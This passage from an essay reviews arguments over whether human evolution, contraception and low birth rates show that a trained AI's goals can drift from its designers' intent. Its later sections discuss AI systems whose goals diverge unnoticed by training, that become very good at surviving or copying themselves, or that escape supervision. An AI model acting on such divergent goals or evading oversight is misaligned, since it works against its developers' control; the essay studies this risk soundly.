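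He also disputes that contraception suddenly separated sex from reproduction. Foragers have long limited their families by infanticide. Among the Ache, parents killed about one child in five, and in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. For their children to survive, parents therefore had to want children and not just sex. Most people still do, since in a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted any.

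The history of infanticide shows that people could limit their families long before modern contraception, but it doesn't show that doing so had the same effect on fitness as it does now. A forager who already had a toddler to carry might have lost both children by trying to raise another, while a couple in Uppsala faced no comparable risk. If the same judgement about how many children a family can manage once saved children's lives and now only leads to better schooling, the mismatch hypothesis describes the change well.

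Critics of Sotala's argument reply that the colours selection favours are not arbitrary. Dark and pale moths each spread when their colour helped them survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction mattered throughout, so it is reasonable to treat them as the objective. In Sotala's breeder example, by contrast, the breeder's preference for a colour comes first and determines which moths reproduce.

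Sotala's view would clear human drives of failing their objective without relying on the adaptive hypothesis. If our ancestors were selected for caring about their offspring, then Ingrid has that trait, however many great-grandchildren she has. But this defence uses an objective other than fitness. If the objective is fitness, the number of descendants still matters.

In a later exchange, Sotala accepted a milder version of the argument he was criticizing. In that version, a drive stays the same while its consequences change, so a trained AI system might stop producing the results its designers intended. He still rejected the claim that human history gives us strong reason to expect an AI system's behaviour to become almost unrecognizable. Low fertility is evidence for the milder version. The Uppsala cohort had far too few children to maximize fitness, but most still married and had children.

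### Doing well at the parts

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger dynomight instead separates two questions. The first is how well people still pursue the simpler goals that fitness depended on in the past, such as finding food and attracting a mate. The second is whether pursuing those goals still leads to fitness.

If we judged evolution only by goals that people happen to pursue today, dynomight points out, it would seem to have done an excellent job of making us watch short videos on our phones. The post avoids this by using a list that the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and others based on how goals relate to reproduction. It scores each goal out of 10, where 10 means that modern people pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did.

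| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediate physical needs | 9.5 |
| Protecting oneself | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |

The average score is 8.2, though dynomight admits making up the numbers. Even so, people clearly still care about food, safety, respect and children. Parenting gets a fairly high score despite falling birth rates because people freeze eggs, go through difficult fertility treatment and adopt children at great cost.

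But pursuing these goals no longer maximizes fitness. Today the most effective way to spread one's genes would be to neglect almost all of these goals and donate sperm or eggs to as many people as possible. One Dutch man may have fathered 1,000 children through sperm donation. No ancestor could have done this, so people did not evolve a desire to. In dynomight's view, intelligence makes the problem worse, because people who can plan are better at finding ways to satisfy a desire without the result it used to bring.

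The post also considers the opposite conclusion. Few people think about becoming prolific sperm donors, so perhaps birth rates are falling mainly because people do not care enough about parenting. And if human drives had failed completely, birth control might have ended human reproduction, but people still go to great lengths to have children.

A single score for parenting doesn't distinguish caring for children from wanting more of them. In the economic example, when the return to spending on child quality rose, parents had half as many children but spent the same total on them. Those parents might deserve 10 for how much they invest in each child and 5 for how many they have. Scoring the goals separately also leaves out conflicts between them. Status got a perfect score, but the time and money people put into it may stop them from having another child.

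### The survival of humanity

Other defences point to the success of humanity as a whole. Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) treats selection very broadly, as the tendency for whatever is good at existing to persist. On this view, selection acts on ideas, tools and even rocks as well as genes. Humanity could spread through the galaxy and last for an extremely long time, so people may be serving the objective very well even if they have few children. Grace acknowledges that humanity might also destroy itself.

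Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans have done well as measured by genetic fitness itself. He notes that people have used something like condoms for at least 5,000 years and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. Humanity still grew to more than eight billion, which is good evidence that the ability to prevent births does not by itself lead to extinction.

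Population growth, however, does not show that individuals maximize their fitness. Natural selection favours individuals who leave more descendants than others, and Gwern objected to Grace that it can do so even when those individuals are driving their whole group to extinction. Conversely, a couple with one child may belong to a flourishing species while their own line shrinks. The adaptive hypothesis is about whether that couple would have had more descendants with a second child, which we cannot infer from the size of the human population.

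Another commenter on Grace's essay argued that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so humanity might spread through the galaxy for reasons unrelated to fitness. Others pointed out that Grace's argument does little to ease worries about AI. If it applies to AI systems, it suggests they will become very good at surviving, which is different from doing what their designers want.

The discussion *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* distinguishes success so far from robust success. The two sides agree that human brains have served fitness up to now but disagree about whether they would keep doing so in very different conditions. One participant suggests that people who explicitly maximize their fitness would be weak evidence that the success is robust. If the mismatch hypothesis is right, modern birth rates are evidence against robustness, because conditions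 have already changed and people's behaviour has not kept up.

Tekofsky expected selection to make people who strongly want children outnumber those who do not within a few generations. Collins and Page built the same kind of selection into their population forecasts. A commenter replied that this would show selection acting on the population, not that any individual was maximizing fitness. Selection would also probably produce a stronger desire for children, which is still a proxy for fitness. Parents with that desire might be the first to accept the treatment that removed their children's DNA.

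### What the argument implies for AI

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI system could come to value something that resembles kindness only under the conditions of its training. With more powerful technology, it might find the equivalent of birth control, a way to satisfy that value without doing anything people would recognize as kind. They likewise expect human desires and genetic fitness to diverge further as people find new ways to get what they want.

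In another passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky explains why an AI system's abilities might hold up better than its goals. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, so training can correct the beliefs. But if its goals match the intended ones in every situation it meets during training and differ elsewhere, training doesn't reveal the error. Similarly, people who misunderstand gravity soon find out, but a couple who stop at one child may never notice any effect on their fitness.

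Pope (2023) rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He notes that each generation of animals learns over billions of steps and then dies, losing everything it has learned, while evolution adjusts only the traits that the next generation starts with. In the discussion of Soares's post, he added that evolution can therefore influence people's values only indirectly, through how their brains learn and what they find rewarding. AI developers mostly use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve its performance, so they directly change the system that does the thinking. Payor replied that gradient descent takes no more account than evolution does of how a system gets its results, since it only favours small changes that improve them.

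Sotala draws the most optimistic conclusion. People evolved to want many things, so it is unsurprising that they sometimes put other things ahead of having children. Developers can train an AI system for one purpose throughout, so he thinks its goals might hold up better than ours have. Dynomight agrees that developers can choose the goal, but worries that if AI systems start learning from each other, ideas that lead systems to copy themselves will spread, whatever goal the developers chose.

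Byrnes also considers evolution a poor analogy for training advanced AI, but he is still mostly pessimistic. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. A system that makes its own discoveries can give itself options that never came up in training, as human societies did when they invented contraception. Byrnes thinks an AI system that learned without supervision could do the same.
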